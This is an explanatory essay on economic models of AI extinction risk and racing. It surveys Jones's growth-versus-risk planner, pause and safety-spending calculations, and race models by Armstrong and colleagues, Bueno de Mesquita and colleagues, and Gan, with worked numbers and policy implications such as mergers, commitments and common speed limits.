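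Bostrom worries least about a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to work on safety, because this needs no new authority and is unlikely to become permanent. But he estimates that any developer's lead today is a few months. That might cover the 3.6 months that his model gives for a 5% risk, but not the 1.3 years it gives for a risk of 20% or 50%, so for those risks competitors would have to stop as well. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level when dangerous systems came within reach, both sides could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the biggest data centres were idle.

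## Jones's model of economic growth against extinction risk

Bostrom measures the benefit of speed in years of life, but economists more often measure it in consumption, the goods and services that people use. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for very fast growth in consumption. A revised version, *The AI Dilemma*, appeared in a journal in 2024.

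### How long to run the AI

In Jones's simplest model, a planner acting for everybody decides how many years to run an advanced AI. While it runs, consumption per person grows by 10% a year, five times the average US rate over the past 150 years, and each year carries the same risk that everyone dies. When the planner switches the AI off, the risk disappears, growth stops, and people keep the consumption they have reached. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once.

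Write T for the number of years the AI runs, g for the growth rate, δ for the yearly risk of extinction, c0 for consumption today and u(c) for the wellbeing, or utility, that a person gets from consuming c. The planner maximises

exp(−δT) × u(c0 × exp(gT)).

The first factor is the chance of survival, and the second is the survivors' wellbeing. Population size and the discount rate multiply the whole expression, so neither affects the choice.

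Running the AI for one more year loses δ × u(c), the risk of death times the wellbeing that death would destroy. It gains g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the extra wellbeing from one more unit of consumption. The planner should stop when the two are equal, which happens when

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, as a multiple of a year's consumption. For the United States, Jones puts it at about 6, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a person consumes around $40,000 a year. If the yearly risk is 1%, the right side is 10, and the planner runs the AI until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption. If the risk is 2%, the right side is 5, which is already below 6, so the planner never switches the AI on. Jones says both risk figures are "completely made up".

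In this model, only the ratio of growth to risk matters. If AI tripled both, the planner would reach the same consumption, with the same total risk, in a third of the time. Racing is therefore harmful in the model only if it raises the risk per unit of growth, as people who worry about racing expect it to.

### What more consumption is worth

The planner's choice depends most on the curvature of utility, which is how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Jones measures curvature with a parameter, γ. When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, so going from $40,000 to $80,000 is as good as going from $80,000 to $160,000. When γ is greater than 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and wellbeing has a ceiling.

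For γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average. A person with average consumption today has a utility of 6. Doubling consumption raises it to 6.5, doubling it again raises it to 6.75, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. Someone with these preferences would accept at most a one-in-seven chance of immediate death in exchange for infinite consumption.

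With a yearly risk of 1%, Jones gets the following results.

| Curvature (γ) | Years the AI runs | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

Under logarithmic utility, a year of 10% growth always adds 0.1 to wellbeing. The loss from a 1% extinction risk starts at 0.06 and takes forty years to reach 0.1, because wellbeing rises slowly. With γ = 2, the gain from growth also shrinks as people get richer, and it equals the loss in less than five years.

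The one-in-three gamble is a poor one, even judged only by expected wellbeing. After forty years, survivors have a wellbeing of 10, but the chance of survival is 67%, so the expected value is 6.7, only 12% more than without AI. Stopping after twenty years would achieve more than three quarters of that expected gain with an 18% risk of extinction.

Jones and many other economists consider γ above 1 more realistic. One objection is that the ceiling this puts on wellbeing applies when people just buy more of today's goods. AI might also bring new medicines and other products that no amount of money can buy now, and these could raise the ceiling.

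### Extra years instead of extra goods

In a second model, the planner either adopts the AI permanently, at a one-off risk of extinction, or never adopts it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, either growth rises to 10% or consumption immediately becomes infinite (a "singularity"). Jones also tries a version in which AI halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk at which the planner would adopt the AI.

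| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2 or 3, infinite wealth hardly changes the acceptable risk, while longer lives raise it by more than twenty percentage points. Extra goods improve years that are already good, and that improvement soon nears its upper limit, whereas an extra year of life is as good as the years a person already has. Jones explains that extinction and ordinary mortality are "in the same units", since both take away years of life.

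Most of the increase follows from simple division. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year on top of mortality, so the total discount rate is 2% a year without AI and 1.5% with it. A steady stream of good years is then worth 50 years (1/0.02) at the first rate and about 67 (1/0.015) at the second. The planner would accept up to a 25% risk of extinction for that gain alone. Bostrom values each extra year slightly less than the last, which would lower this figure somewhat.

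Jones also lowers the discount rate until the planner values the distant future almost as much as the present. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk drops to 3.1% if mortality stays the same, because there is more future to lose. If AI halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because all later generations also live longer. Jones's planner must choose between AI now and no AI ever, with no other way to reduce mortality. If humanity could get the same medicine fifty years later at a much lower risk, a patient planner would wait, since fifty years are a tiny part of a very long future. The 91% result is therefore compatible, despite appearances, with Bostrom's argument that anyone who cares about future generations should put safety far ahead of speed.

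### Letting a pause buy safety

Jones mentions that it may be best to delay AI while safety research lowers the risk. Tom Houlden develops this idea in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024), a forum post that explains and extends Jones's paper. Houlden again uses a planner who can switch the AI on and off, but spreads the growth and the risk over time.

The first change lets consumption grow by 2% a year when the AI is off. Under nearly logarithmic utility, with 10% growth and a 1% risk, this shortens the best running time from 37 years to 15. With γ = 2, the planner no longer runs the AI at all. Running the AI is less attractive because it adds 8 percentage points of growth instead of 10, and because people who will get richer anyway have more to lose.

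Houlden then raises the assumed growth rate under AI to 30% a year and considers a six-month pause that cuts the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause is worthwhile only if utility is not very curved and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger cut in risk. It raises the value of the future by about 3% in the best cases and lowers it by around 0.4% in the cases where it is not worthwhile.

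Houlden lets the planner choose the length of the pause, during which the risk falls at 10% or 20% a year. The original results favoured a pause only when safety progress was fast and either the curvature or the discount rate was low. In August 2025, Houlden reported that an error in the code had caused it to find local rather than global optima. The corrected results favour a pause in more cases.

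In a worked example with the same components, γ is 2, growth is 30% with AI and 2% without it, and the yearly risk of running the AI is 1% today. During a ten-year pause, the risk falls at 10% a year, to 0.37%. With or without the pause, the planner then runs the AI until another year of it would do more harm than good. Measured in years of today's consumption per person, a future without AI is worth 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325 at a 2% discount rate.

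| Discount rate | Plan | Years the AI runs | Risk of extinction | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Never run the AI | 0 | 0% | 325.0 |
| 2% | Start now | 2.4 | 2.4% | 328.9 |
| 2% | Start after ten years | 5.0 | 1.8% | 331.8 |
| 5% | Never run the AI | 0 | 0% | 125.7 |
| 5% | Start now | 3.6 | 3.6% | 129.5 |
| 5% | Start after ten years | 6.2 | 2.3% | 129.1 |

At a 2% discount rate, the pause is better than starting now by about three years' consumption per person, and at 5% it is slightly worse. The break-even rate is a little above 4%. Governments tend to use lower rates than that, and Houlden cites 2% for the United States and 3.5% for Britain. Even at 5%, a two-year pause would be slightly better than starting now, so a high discount rate is a reason against a long pause but not a short one.

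Safety progress matters just as much. If the risk fell at only 5% a year, the ten-year pause would barely beat an immediate start at the 2% discount rate, by 329.2 to 328.9. With no progress at all, the pause's value would drop to 326.6. If utility were logarithmic, a planner who started now would run the AI for seventy years, accepting a 50% risk of extinction to raise consumption more than a billionfold, and it is hard to believe that anyone has such preferences.

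### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and asks how much a society should spend to make it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

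In Jones's main example, there is a 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter. If society cares only about people alive today, Jones calculates that it should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If it also cares about one future generation of the same size, the figure rises to 29.5%. Across ten million simulations with different inputs and no concern for future generations, the best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in a third of them, mostly where the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones put the minimum at 1% of American GDP, or over $310 billion a year.

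These figures seem to contain an accounting error, at least in the March 2025 version. Jones estimates that removing the entire avoidable half of the risk would be worth 60% of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 158%. The formula includes ten years of spending in the reduction in risk but only one year in the cost. If both cover ten years, the first dollar buys about 40 cents' worth of safety, and a planner who cares only about people alive today should spend nothing.

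The corrected calculation still supports large spending if the risk is higher. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, with the other inputs unchanged, the calculation supports spending about 8% of GDP a year. At 1%, large spending isn't defensible on purely selfish grounds, but the calculation supports nearly 3% if the planner also cares about one future generation. Nobody knows how much spending a year's GDP on safety would reduce the risk.

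### One planner with an off switch

Jones generously assumes that the planner can switch off a dangerous AI after a few years, ending the danger but keeping the wealth. In the worked example at a 2% discount rate, running an AI forever at a 1% yearly risk would have a value of 230, compared with 325 for never running it. Starting after the ten-year pause, with the risk down to 0.37%, would raise the value to 295, still below 325. Without an off switch, starting now would be better than never running the AI only if the yearly risk were below about 0.13%, or if it fell far enough while the AI was in use.

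The extinction hazard might well fall eventually. *Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner and Trammell, 2024) argues that richer societies have more reason to give up consumption for safety, so the hazard first rises with technology and then declines. Faster growth would then shorten the dangerous middle period. This is a serious argument for speed, but faster growth can raise the total risk if acceleration itself adds enough danger, an exception that matters for AI. Moving faster also does not avoid the danger if most of it is step risk, which comes from developing the technology, however long that takes.

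The steady 10% growth is doubtful too. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that production is a chain of tasks, and the tasks AI cannot yet do limit total output. Growth would therefore speed up only once AI had automated nearly all the tasks. Harm could come much earlier, since an AI that excelled only at programming could help someone hack the financial system or a virology lab. If a 1% yearly risk arrives while growth is still 3%, the ratio of growth to risk is 3, half the 6 needed to justify running the AI for the sake of that growth.

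Modeling a single planner also leaves out disagreements between people. With γ = 2, 10% annual growth and a 1% annual risk of extinction, the average American would want to stop AI development after 4.5 years. Someone with the same preferences but half the average American's consumption would want to continue for more than 11 years, at a total risk of 11%, because additional consumption is worth more to them. Jones sets the value of life from American data, so his planner is more cautious than most of the world's population would be with the same preferences. In another way the planner may not be cautious enough, because Jones, like Bostrom, gives extinction no weight beyond the individual deaths, though he acknowledges that many people would.

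The planner in Jones's model also has no rivals. Jones told Gilson that AI laboratories are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. *The A.I. Dilemma* can therefore show when a world government should stop AI development, but a single company that stopped then would mostly hand the lead to a competitor.

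## Competing developers who trade safety for speed

A developer can lose ground to its competitors just by slowing down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a company that loses customers to a less cautious rival after delaying a release for more testing. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but according to the report there is little evidence on whether these work in the long run. Two models explain how such pressure can make a race more dangerous than any competitor wants. In one, teams of different skill skimp on precautions to get ahead, and in the other, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety.

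### Skill, precautions and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ. It then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as skill minus safety, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the other teams' safety levels.

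The value of µ determines how much skill counts compared with recklessness. If µ is 1.5, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much as it would by moving up two thirds of the skill range. If µ is 10, it gains only as much as it would by moving up a tenth of the range.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − E, where E is the enmity between the teams. If E is 0, a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and if E is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) uses the atomic bomb as an example: the United States took risks to beat Germany that it would presumably not have taken to beat Britain.

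Suppose first that no team knows anybody's skill, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount a, its chance of winning rises by a/µ. A win instead of a loss is worth s × E to it, so it gains a × s × E/µ. But it also adds a to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when

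s = µ / (n × E),

or s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

Two teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1.5 each choose a safety level of 0.75, so the race carries a 25% risk of disaster. If one team lowered its level by another 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by 0.67 percentage points. Since a win has a 75% chance of ending well, this would add half a point to the team's chance of building a successful AI, but the extra danger in its own wins would subtract the same amount. Each team still wins half the time, as it would if both took full precautions, but its chance of building a successful AI has fallen from 50% to 37.5%.

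### What the teams know about each other

If each team knows its own skill but not its rivals', weak teams become reckless. Precautions only matter to a team if it wins, and a weak team is unlikely to win if it takes them. Stronger teams must then cut their own precautions a little to stay ahead. In equilibrium, a team with skill x chooses a safety level of x / (E × (n − 1) + 1), up to a maximum of 1. In the example, this is half its skill. The more skilled team always wins and has an average skill of 1, so its safety level averages 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. This is twice the risk when teams don't know anyone's skill, including their own.

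If the developers know each other's skill, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. Suppose the leader has a skill of 1.2 and its rival 0.8, again with an enmity of 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the rival could overtake it by setting its own safety just below 0.2, and it would prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat. If the leader chose 0.4, the rival could at best draw level, and only by dropping all its precautions. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, so halving the enmity here would double the leader's safety to 0.8.

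The table applies the paper's formulas to several cases.

| Teams | Enmity | Range of skill (µ) | Risk if nobody knows any skill | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams have no information about capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to this position, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. That is much harder to believe of companies that now compare their models on public tests.

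Whether public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge depends on the other inputs. When skill matters a lot, private knowledge is far safer, because a reckless team can win only if all the others are weak too. With public knowledge, two strong teams close in skill are enough to make the race dangerous. But when both enmity and the range of skill are small, public knowledge can be safer, as in the second and fourth rows.

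Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot. With a µ of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams, building trust between them, and favouring research in which skimping on safety brings little advantage. But even if trust reduced enmity almost to zero, their formula would still give a 15% risk in the two-team example if each team knew only its own skill. A weak team that took more precautions would only let a still weaker and more reckless one win, so the reason careful laboratories usually give for hurrying is correct in this setting.

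### When a small lead does not settle the race

In these calculations, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. In a preliminary draft, Emery and colleagues add luck to a race between two competitors. The chance of winning rises smoothly with the lead, at a rate they call decisiveness. At a decisiveness of 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%. If decisiveness is infinite, their model is the same as the original.

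The race is generally safer when luck plays a larger part in it, because cutting corners gives less of an advantage. If everyone's capabilities are public, competitors who are far apart can both take fewer risks, while those who are close have a reason to race harder. When luck plays a large enough part, the first effect outweighs the second, and publishing capabilities lowers the risk. A competitor that knows only its own capability can never be sure that the race is already decided, so it keeps cutting corners.

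In the case that Emery and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if decisiveness exceeds about 6. The original formulas give a risk of 49% for both kinds of knowledge with these inputs, so a modest amount of luck was enough to make private knowledge more dangerous. With a wider range of skill, the original formulas give a much larger gap between the two risks, and reversing it might take more luck.

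How a regulator should use this result depends on how progress happens. If it comes from training known kinds of models on more computing power, a small lead may be decisive, and Emery and colleagues think developers should then obscure how well they are doing. If many different routes might lead to transformative AI, openness is better. But openness helps by revealing large gaps, and Bostrom estimates that any developer's lead today is a few months, so rivals would mostly learn from published capabilities that they are close.

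Both papers treat the race as a one-time choice. When rivals can watch each other and respond over time, information can also help them keep an agreement to go slowly, which is hard to do if nobody can see who is breaking it.

Emery and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions count for more, up to equal weight with the winner's. One reason is that losers tend to be the weaker competitors, who take fewer precautions. The other is that each competitor's precautions slow only itself but benefit both, so each is tempted to rely on the other's. A rule that covered only the leading developer would not address either problem.

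### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, adding a team doesn't reduce the other teams' resources, but in the real industry a new firm competes for the same chips and researchers. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) account for this in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* by modelling firms that share a fixed pool of resources. Resources devoted to speed raise a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while those devoted to safety lower the risk of existential catastrophe but delay AGI. They find that splitting the industry into more firms moves resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of catastrophe.

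A simplified version, with invented numbers and not the paper's equations, shows why. Identical firms divide the pool equally, and each firm's chance of being first is its share of the industry's total speed. Success is worth one prize to the winner and nothing to the others. Doom is a loss of nine prizes for every firm, whoever causes it. If a firm raises its spending on speed by 1%, the risk of doom from its AGI, p, rises by 0.6% of its current level. For now, the firms don't care when AGI arrives.

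When one of n firms raises its speed by 1%, its chance of winning rises by only (n − 1)/n of 1%, because its own speed is part of the total. With two firms this is half a percent, and with ten firms it is 0.9%. A firm in a crowded industry therefore gets more out of each increase in speed. Each extra win brings the prize with probability 1 − p. Against this, the firm's own wins become more dangerous, and doom after a win costs it ten prizes, the one it would have had and the nine lost in the catastrophe. The firm stops speeding up when

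(n − 1)/n × (1 − p) = 0.6 × 10 × p,

which gives p = (n − 1)/(7n − 1).

| Firms | Total speed (two firms = 1) | Risk of doom | Value of reaching AGI first, in prizes | Value of the whole race to each firm, in prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 7.7% | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 10.0% | 0 | −0.60 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 11.8% | −0.18 | −0.88 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 13.0% | −0.30 | −1.09 |

With two firms, the expected payoff from reaching AGI first is positive. With three, it is zero because the prize and the risk of doom cancel out exactly. With more than three, it is negative, yet all the firms keep racing.

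Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find such a critical number of firms in their full model. In an explanation published by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of them work, Dziuda points out that doom harms a firm whether or not it takes part, so it may "as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". In the simplified version, if one of five firms dropped out, the other four would race on at an 11.1% risk, and the firm that left would expect to lose 1.00 prizes, compared with 0.88 if it stayed in. All five would prefer that nobody built AGI, but no firm can bring that about alone.

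*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the model of two rival states mentioned earlier, contains a stronger version of this argument. The paper describes a "cancellation effect" in which a catastrophe that hits everyone equally drops out of the comparison between racing and holding back, so its size deters nobody. That is too strong for firms that can choose their level of safety. Only the harm that rivals would cause anyway drops out, and each firm still wants to avoid causing doom itself. In the simplified version with five firms, doubling the harm from doom therefore lowers the risk from 11.8% to 6.6%.

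Economists disagree about whether each additional competitor increases the danger. Polborn (2025) finds that the danger arises as soon as there are two competitors and that further ones reduce recklessness. In that model, all competitors choose the same level of activity, and the most reckless one determines which levels can last. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can also cause too much delay. A firm that wants to be first may deploy too early, especially if the competing systems use similar technology, but it may also hold back to learn from its rivals' experiments at no cost to itself. So a regulator can't infer the danger from the number of firms alone, and also needs to know what a newcomer contributes and what it takes from the others.

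### Why more resources can make firms safer

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources, such as computing power, always brings AGI sooner. It lowers the risk of doom once AGI arrives if there are fewer firms than the critical number, and raises that risk if there are more.

A likely reason is that firms care about when AGI comes as well as who builds it. Below the critical number, AGI is worth having, so a firm wants to move fast both to beat its rivals and to get the benefits early. If all firms have more resources, AGI will come soon anyway, so the second motive weakens and firms can put more of their resources into safety.

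Above the critical number, reaching AGI has a negative expected value, so a firm would prefer it to come later. This preference restrains the firm slightly but does not stop it from racing. If more resources bring AGI close regardless of what any single firm does, holding back delays AGI less, so the restraint weakens and firms take more risk. At the critical number, a firm is indifferent to when AGI arrives, so timing does not affect its decision.

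A tax on chips could therefore backfire in an industry with few firms, because it would delay AGI but leave the firms with less to spend on safety. In a crowded industry, the same tax would both delay AGI and make it safer. Nobody has established whether the present industry is above or below the critical number of firms, because that number depends on the size of the prize, the harm from a catastrophe and how much risk safety spending removes.

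### Mergers, limits, promises and a public project

For these reasons, Dziuda prefers reducing the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both progress and safety. In the simplified version, merging five firms into three lowers the risk from 11.8% to 10%, and merging them into two lowers it to 7.7%. Mergers would also concentrate power and weaken price competition, and these figures don't include either effect.

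A credible promise to slow down can help even if the number of firms stays the same. According to UChicago Harris, if one company convincingly commits to a slower and safer course, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. The two firms in the table each expect to lose 0.23 prizes. If one cuts its speed by 20% and the other doesn't react, the first expects to lose 0.24. But if the rival knows about the cut and believes it will last, its best choice is to slow down by about 12%. The first firm then expects to lose only 0.18, and the risk of doom falls from 7.7% to 6.9%. This benefit depends on the rival believing the promise, and in practice a company can reverse its own policy whenever a competitor releases something impressive.

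A common rule avoids that difficulty if governments can enforce it. Because it binds every firm, it relieves each of them of the pressure to sacrifice safety, so supporting it can be in a firm's own interest. Bueno de Mesquita thinks this may explain why some heads of AI companies ask for regulation while they invest billions in the race. Their requests are weak evidence of public spirit, but they are not necessarily hypocritical.

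The paper also argues that a public AI project that puts safety before speed has merit, because it might reach AGI more safely than a private firm would and might encourage private firms to be more careful. The abstract claims only that cautious public entry helps in some environments, and the simplified version suggests why the claim is limited. If a public project replaces one of the two firms and runs at half that firm's speed, the remaining firm slows down by a third, and the risk falls from 7.7% to 5.6%. If the project joins the two firms as a third competitor with its own resources, they speed up by about 11%, and the risk barely changes, falling to 7.6%. Other assumptions would give other numbers, but a government that wants to slow a race should ask whether its project would replace a competitor or add one.

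### How big the prize is, and whether safety slows a firm down

Both models assume a large reward for coming first. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI will be extremely powerful. They set its value to the winner at 1, so the stakes vary only with enmity, the share of that value a team loses when a rival succeeds. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that firms believe being first is enormously valuable. This belief makes firms race, so the model could describe their behaviour correctly even if the belief were mistaken. At present, several companies make money from models of similar ability. If the AGI market were similar, with good profits for second place, the pressure to neglect safety would be weaker than in either model.

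Safety work cannot speed a team up in either model. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each unit of safety lowers the team's score by one unit, while Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give firms a budget to divide between safety and speed. The trade-off is real for some precautions, such as months of testing before a release, but doubtful for others. An AI system that reliably does what its users ask is safer and easier to sell, and a laboratory can delegate more of its research to it. Emery and colleagues cite a 2021 model by Stafford and others in which safety and research progress complement each other.

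Competing developers would provide that kind of safety without any agreement. The danger is that they will skip precautions that cost more than they earn, and nobody knows how much of the catastrophe probability depends on those precautions. Emery and colleagues also note that developers in their model know exactly how much safety their efforts produce. Real developers who are unsure may spend less on safety, which would make the race more dangerous than calculated here. The next model, Gan's, has three laboratories and uses months and computing power instead of invented units of skill and prizes.

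## Three racing laboratories compared with a common speed limit

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan calculates that a common speed limit would increase the time three competing laboratories take to develop advanced AI from 18 months to 69. It would also reduce the probability of a catastrophe, defined as a disastrous failure of AI or a loss of human control over it, from 75% to 6%. Each of Gan's laboratories has its own computing power, which keeps growing however the laboratory uses it, whereas the firms in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources.

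### How the model works

Gan models the takeoff period, the time from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period. In a race, each laboratory devotes 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

Computing power, K, doubles every six months. If a laboratory devotes a share x of it to capability research, capability grows at the speed

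φ(F) × √(x × K).

Because of the square root, a laboratory needs four times as much computing power to go twice as fast. The other factor, φ(F), represents how much AI speeds up AI research. It grows tenfold over the takeoff period, so progress accelerates sharply. Racing laboratories need about 15 months to get halfway and only three more to finish.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which makes all later systems less dangerous. The hazard per month is

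[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × exp(−S).

Here h(F) is the state risk of having a system of capability F in use, and k(F) × speed is the step risk of advancing to a stronger one. Safety research with 5% of the computing power adds 0.086 to S each month, so a year of it cuts every later hazard by nearly two thirds. Quadrupling that share speeds up learning by only half, partly because half of the learning comes from studying models the laboratory already has in use, which needs none of this computing power.

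*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by Gan, uses the same model of the takeoff period and reports that in a race the monthly hazard rises from 0.0047 at the start of the period to 1.20 at the end. At that final rate, the chance of a catastrophe within a month would be 70%. The cumulative hazard is 1.39, which gives the 75% probability, and three quarters of that hazard falls in the last three months. Laboratories that slow down reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but they also spend more time at that level.

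### Why halving research adds only four months

With Gan's inputs, a laboratory that devotes a constant share x to capability research completes the takeoff period in

T = 12 × log2(1 + 1.83 × √(0.5 / x))

months, where log2 is the logarithm to base 2. A share of 50% gives 18 months, and a share of 25% gives 22.1.

Research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so halving the share slows research by only 29%. After 18 months, the slower laboratory has done 71% of the necessary research. By then it has eight times as much computing power as at the start, which makes its research 2.8 times as fast for AI of the same ability, so it finishes the rest in about four months.

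A rule that stretches the takeoff period to 69 months has to be far stricter, limiting capability research to 0.06% of computing power, less than an eight-hundredth of the racing share. Computing power grows almost 3,000-fold over those 69 months, so by the end 0.06% of it is more than the laboratory's total at the start. Gan assumes that this growth continues under any rule. But investors might not pay for it through nearly six years of slow progress, in which case the same limit would delay AI much longer.

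### The value of a month

Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the cumulative hazard that one more month of delay removes. If H(x) is the cumulative hazard at research share x, and τ(x) is the number of months saved per unit of additional research share, then

V(x) = H′(x) / τ(x),

where H′(x) is the hazard that the same small increase in research adds, also per unit.

At the racing pace, V is 0.083, or 8.3% a month. An extra month of safety knowledge cuts the cumulative hazard by about 0.11, and the extra exposure adds about 0.03. A month's delay therefore lowers the cumulative hazard from 1.39 to 1.30 and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

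The value of a month of delay, V, falls as the laboratories slow down, because less danger remains for new knowledge to remove. At the pace set by the common rule, V is only 0.25% a month. How far a laboratory will slow down depends on the lowest V it will accept for another month of delay.

### When to stop slowing down

If no catastrophe occurs, each laboratory keeps a business worth B, and the winner also gets a prize, Π, for commercial leadership. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys everything for all of them. A laboratory's expected payoff is

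exp(−H) × exp(−rT) × (B + Π × p),

where H is the industry's cumulative hazard, T is the laboratory's own arrival date, p is its chance of winning the prize, and r is the discount rate. Gan sets r at 0.25% a month, or 3% a year, and makes the prize three times as large as B. With three laboratories, the prize is then half of the industry's total value. Gan writes this fraction as π.

Suppose first that a common rule delays all the laboratories by a month. The cumulative hazard falls by V, and the value of everything they will receive falls by r. One of them still wins the prize, so the industry as a whole loses nothing there. The rule should keep slowing them down until

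V = r,

which is 0.25% a month.

Now let each of the N laboratories choose its own speed, but award the prize by lottery. A laboratory that waits another month still loses r. However, it lowers only the hazard from its own systems, which is one Nth of the total, so it removes V/N instead of V. It stops slowing down when V/N = r, or

V = Nr,

which is 0.75% a month for three laboratories. They stop too early because each pays for its own delay while the others share the benefit. Gan calls this the hazard externality.

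In a race, a laboratory that waits also becomes less likely to win the prize. Each month of lead multiplies its odds against a rival by exp(κ). Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies the odds by 2.5, and a laboratory a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time. If all three are level, a month's delay lowers a laboratory's chance of winning by κ × 1/3 × 2/3, or 1.7 percentage points. With a prize of 3B, this is a loss of 0.05B out of an expected 2B, or 2.5%. Adding the discount rate brings the cost of the delay to 2.75%. Since a laboratory removes only a third of V by waiting, V must be at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. For N laboratories, the formula is

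V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

These conditions also imply that the industry would jointly choose the racing pace only if its discount rate, r, were 8.3% a month, or 99% a year, because a common rule stops at V = r. At a discount rate of 9% a year, three times Gan's, a common rule would still lengthen the takeoff period to 55 months.

### What a common rule achieves

The table gives the pace and the risk in each case. The last column gives the share of the value at stake that the laboratories can expect to keep, which is the chance of survival multiplied by the discount for waiting.

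| Arrangement | Research share | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability | Expected value kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 24% |
| Race in which each laboratory counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% | 61% |
| Separate choices, prize awarded by lottery | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% | 77% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% | 79% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% | 49% |

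The laboratories would keep more than three times as much value under the common rule as in a race. Most of this gain comes well before month 69. Extending the wait from 55 months to 69 halves the remaining risk but raises the expected value by only about two percentage points, because profits also arrive later.

The contest for the prize and the hazard externality reinforce each other. A laboratory that counts only a third of the hazard it adds gives three times as much relative weight to its gains from speed, including better odds of winning. The share of the danger attributed to the contest therefore depends on which factor is removed first. Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between the race and the common rule if Gan removes it first, but only 39% if Gan removes the hazard externality first. The average is 65%.

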